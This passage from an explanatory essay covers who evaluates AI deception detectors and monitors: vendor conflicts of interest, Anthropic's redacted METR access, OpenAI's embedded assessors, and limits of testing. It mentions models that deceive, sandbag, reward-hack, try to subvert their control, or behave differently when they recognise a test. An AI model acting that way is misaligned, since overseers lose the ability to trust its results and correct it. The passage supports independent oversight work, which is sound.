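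### Who should run the test?

Jabarian and Imas declared no financial interest in the detectors they tested, but much of the other evidence on text detectors comes from the companies that sell them. Requarth describes a University of Maryland study that used Pangram to scan 250,000 newspaper articles and reported that 9% of US news contained AI-generated text. Four of its authors were Pangram employees. After the study, Pangram's chief executive urged publishers to moderate such text strictly and publicly accused individual journalists, while the company sold the tool used to detect it.

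The conflict of interest doesn't make Pangram's figures wrong. After talking to independent computer scientists, Requarth added a correction in April 2026 and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by AI. But a company that tests its own product chooses the test cases and decides which results to publish. Outsiders could check Pangram because they could collect old human-written texts and pay for access.

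Outsiders usually can't do the same for an AI developer's internal monitors. The developer often builds the monitor, trains the model it watches, writes the test cases and decides whether the results are good enough to release the model. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

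Two companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

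Those redactions can be extensive. Three weeks later, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust METR about the contents of the missing evidence. If Anthropic redacted an evaluation of a deception monitor in the same way, the most useful parts to keep would be the counts of cases and errors, which reveal little about how the monitor works.

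In September, before the terms were announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks it would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. The right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, but not the point about access, because an evaluator who expects to lose access over a harsh report has a reason to soften it.

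OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Two of the projects bear directly on deception:

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Subject | How well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, and whether reasoning relevant to this would be detectable |
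| Openness about limits | Will report which requests for access OpenAI declined | May publish the conditions and limitations of its work |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can use a few models, read their unedited reasoning, and review selected evaluations and many past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted results.

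The restriction on internal models is serious because a monitor may work on a released model and fail on a newer one inside the company, and the public would learn only about the released model. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes access with "scoped rules". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

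Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. An outside evaluator could use this kind of access to write its own test cases, keep them secret until the developer has fixed the threshold, and publish the counts for every group. Secret test cases are hard for others to repeat, but the evaluator could release each set once it has a replacement.

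### What better reporting can't fix

All these checks measure how a detector performs on the kinds of deception that researchers know how to produce. Researchers have few agreed examples of strategic deception, and perhaps none from natural settings. An evaluation can report a TPR of 95% on factual lies and 90% on sandbagging, but it may need to report the TPR on strategic deception as unknown, however many test cases of the other kinds it includes.

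The 3/n rule has a similar limit because it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the detector will be used on. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, both its honest and its deceptive replies may be unlike those it gives in normal use, however many the researchers collect. Researchers also need an estimate of how often the model deceives to calculate the precision of an alarm.

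The results also go out of date. Jabarian and Imas expect text detectors and evasion tools to keep changing, and recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Deception detectors need audits at least as often. A developer should also repeat the evaluation with each new model, since results for one may not hold for the next.
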